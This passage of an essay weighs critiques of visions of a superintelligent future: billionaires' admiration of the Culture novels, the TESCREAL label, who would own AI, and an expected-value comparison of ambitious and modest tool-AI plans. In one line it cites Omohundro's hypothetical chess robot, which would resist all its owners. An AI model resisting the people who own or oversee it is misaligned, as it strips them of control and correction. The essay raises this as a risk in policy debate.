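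Others make related criticisms of the dream itself. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a promise that technology will fix a broken world, which leaves no obvious role for politics. Boucher and McAvan, in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, examine why billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. They argue that the utopia in these books justifies social upheaval and authoritarian methods in the present, pointing to Special Circumstances, the Culture's branch for dirty work. A billionaire's taste in novels is weak evidence about the cause of his politics, but anyone who expects a near-perfect future has a ready excuse for breaking rules to get there.

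Grba's own case is uneven. He cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and cryptocurrency entrepreneur sentenced to 25 years for fraud in 2024. That reflects badly on effective altruism's choice of donors, but has no bearing on whether a tool is safer than an agent. He also treats superintelligence as an assumption that can't support policy. That position is much harder to maintain now that agents lead part of the research at Anthropic. His point about ownership is sounder, and it becomes more pressing as the machines become more capable.

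The popular label "TESCREAL" hasn't helped the debate. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined it for a loose group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley, beginning with transhumanism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. People who share some of these beliefs disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all, so labeling a proposal can't replace checking who would control the machine.

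Some of the proposals do deal with institutions. Aguirre's and Foresight's, for example, both include public shares in AI. MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor. He addressed which governments would hold the power, but not how much say their citizens would have. A reader of Huang's essay asked for something more local, "civic infrastructure" where communities could deliberate and where evidence and dissent would stay attached to a claim as it spread.

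The charge is therefore fair against visions that describe only a machine and its cures, but not against Aguirre's. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that AI isn't inevitable and reflects human decisions about what to build and who benefits. Critics of ownership often discuss who benefits and neglect what to build, so the charge can apply to them too. A cooperative owned equally by every citizen could still build Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist all those owners as firmly as it would resist a single owner.

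### Modesty in a dangerous transition

MacAskill's formula can also test whether a modest plan is a mistake. Suppose an ambitious plan would give a surviving society 30% of the best possible value, but the race to carry it out leaves a 60% chance of surviving. Its expected value is then 18%. A modest plan based on tools might give a surviving society 20% of the best possible value but raise the chance of survival to 95%, for an expected value of 19%, almost the same as the ambitious plan's.

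The comparison changes if people can build on the modest plan. The plan is worth 38% if people use the years of safety to improve their institutions and eventually reach 40%. It is worth only 9.5% if the owners of the tools use those years to make themselves impossible to remove and the society stays at 10%. Whether people can still change the interim arrangement therefore matters more than how good life is under it.

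This is why the complaint about institutions is the most damaging of the three for proposals that call themselves temporary. A tool AI programme can leave the questions of what people should do with distant galaxies, and whether AI should one day inherit them, to people who know more. But it can't put off the question of who controls the tools in the meantime, because whoever does will have a large say in when the interim ends. The 2026 survey of positive visions found that most of them skip these years, which is a lack of ambition in a proposal whose main purpose is to get through them.
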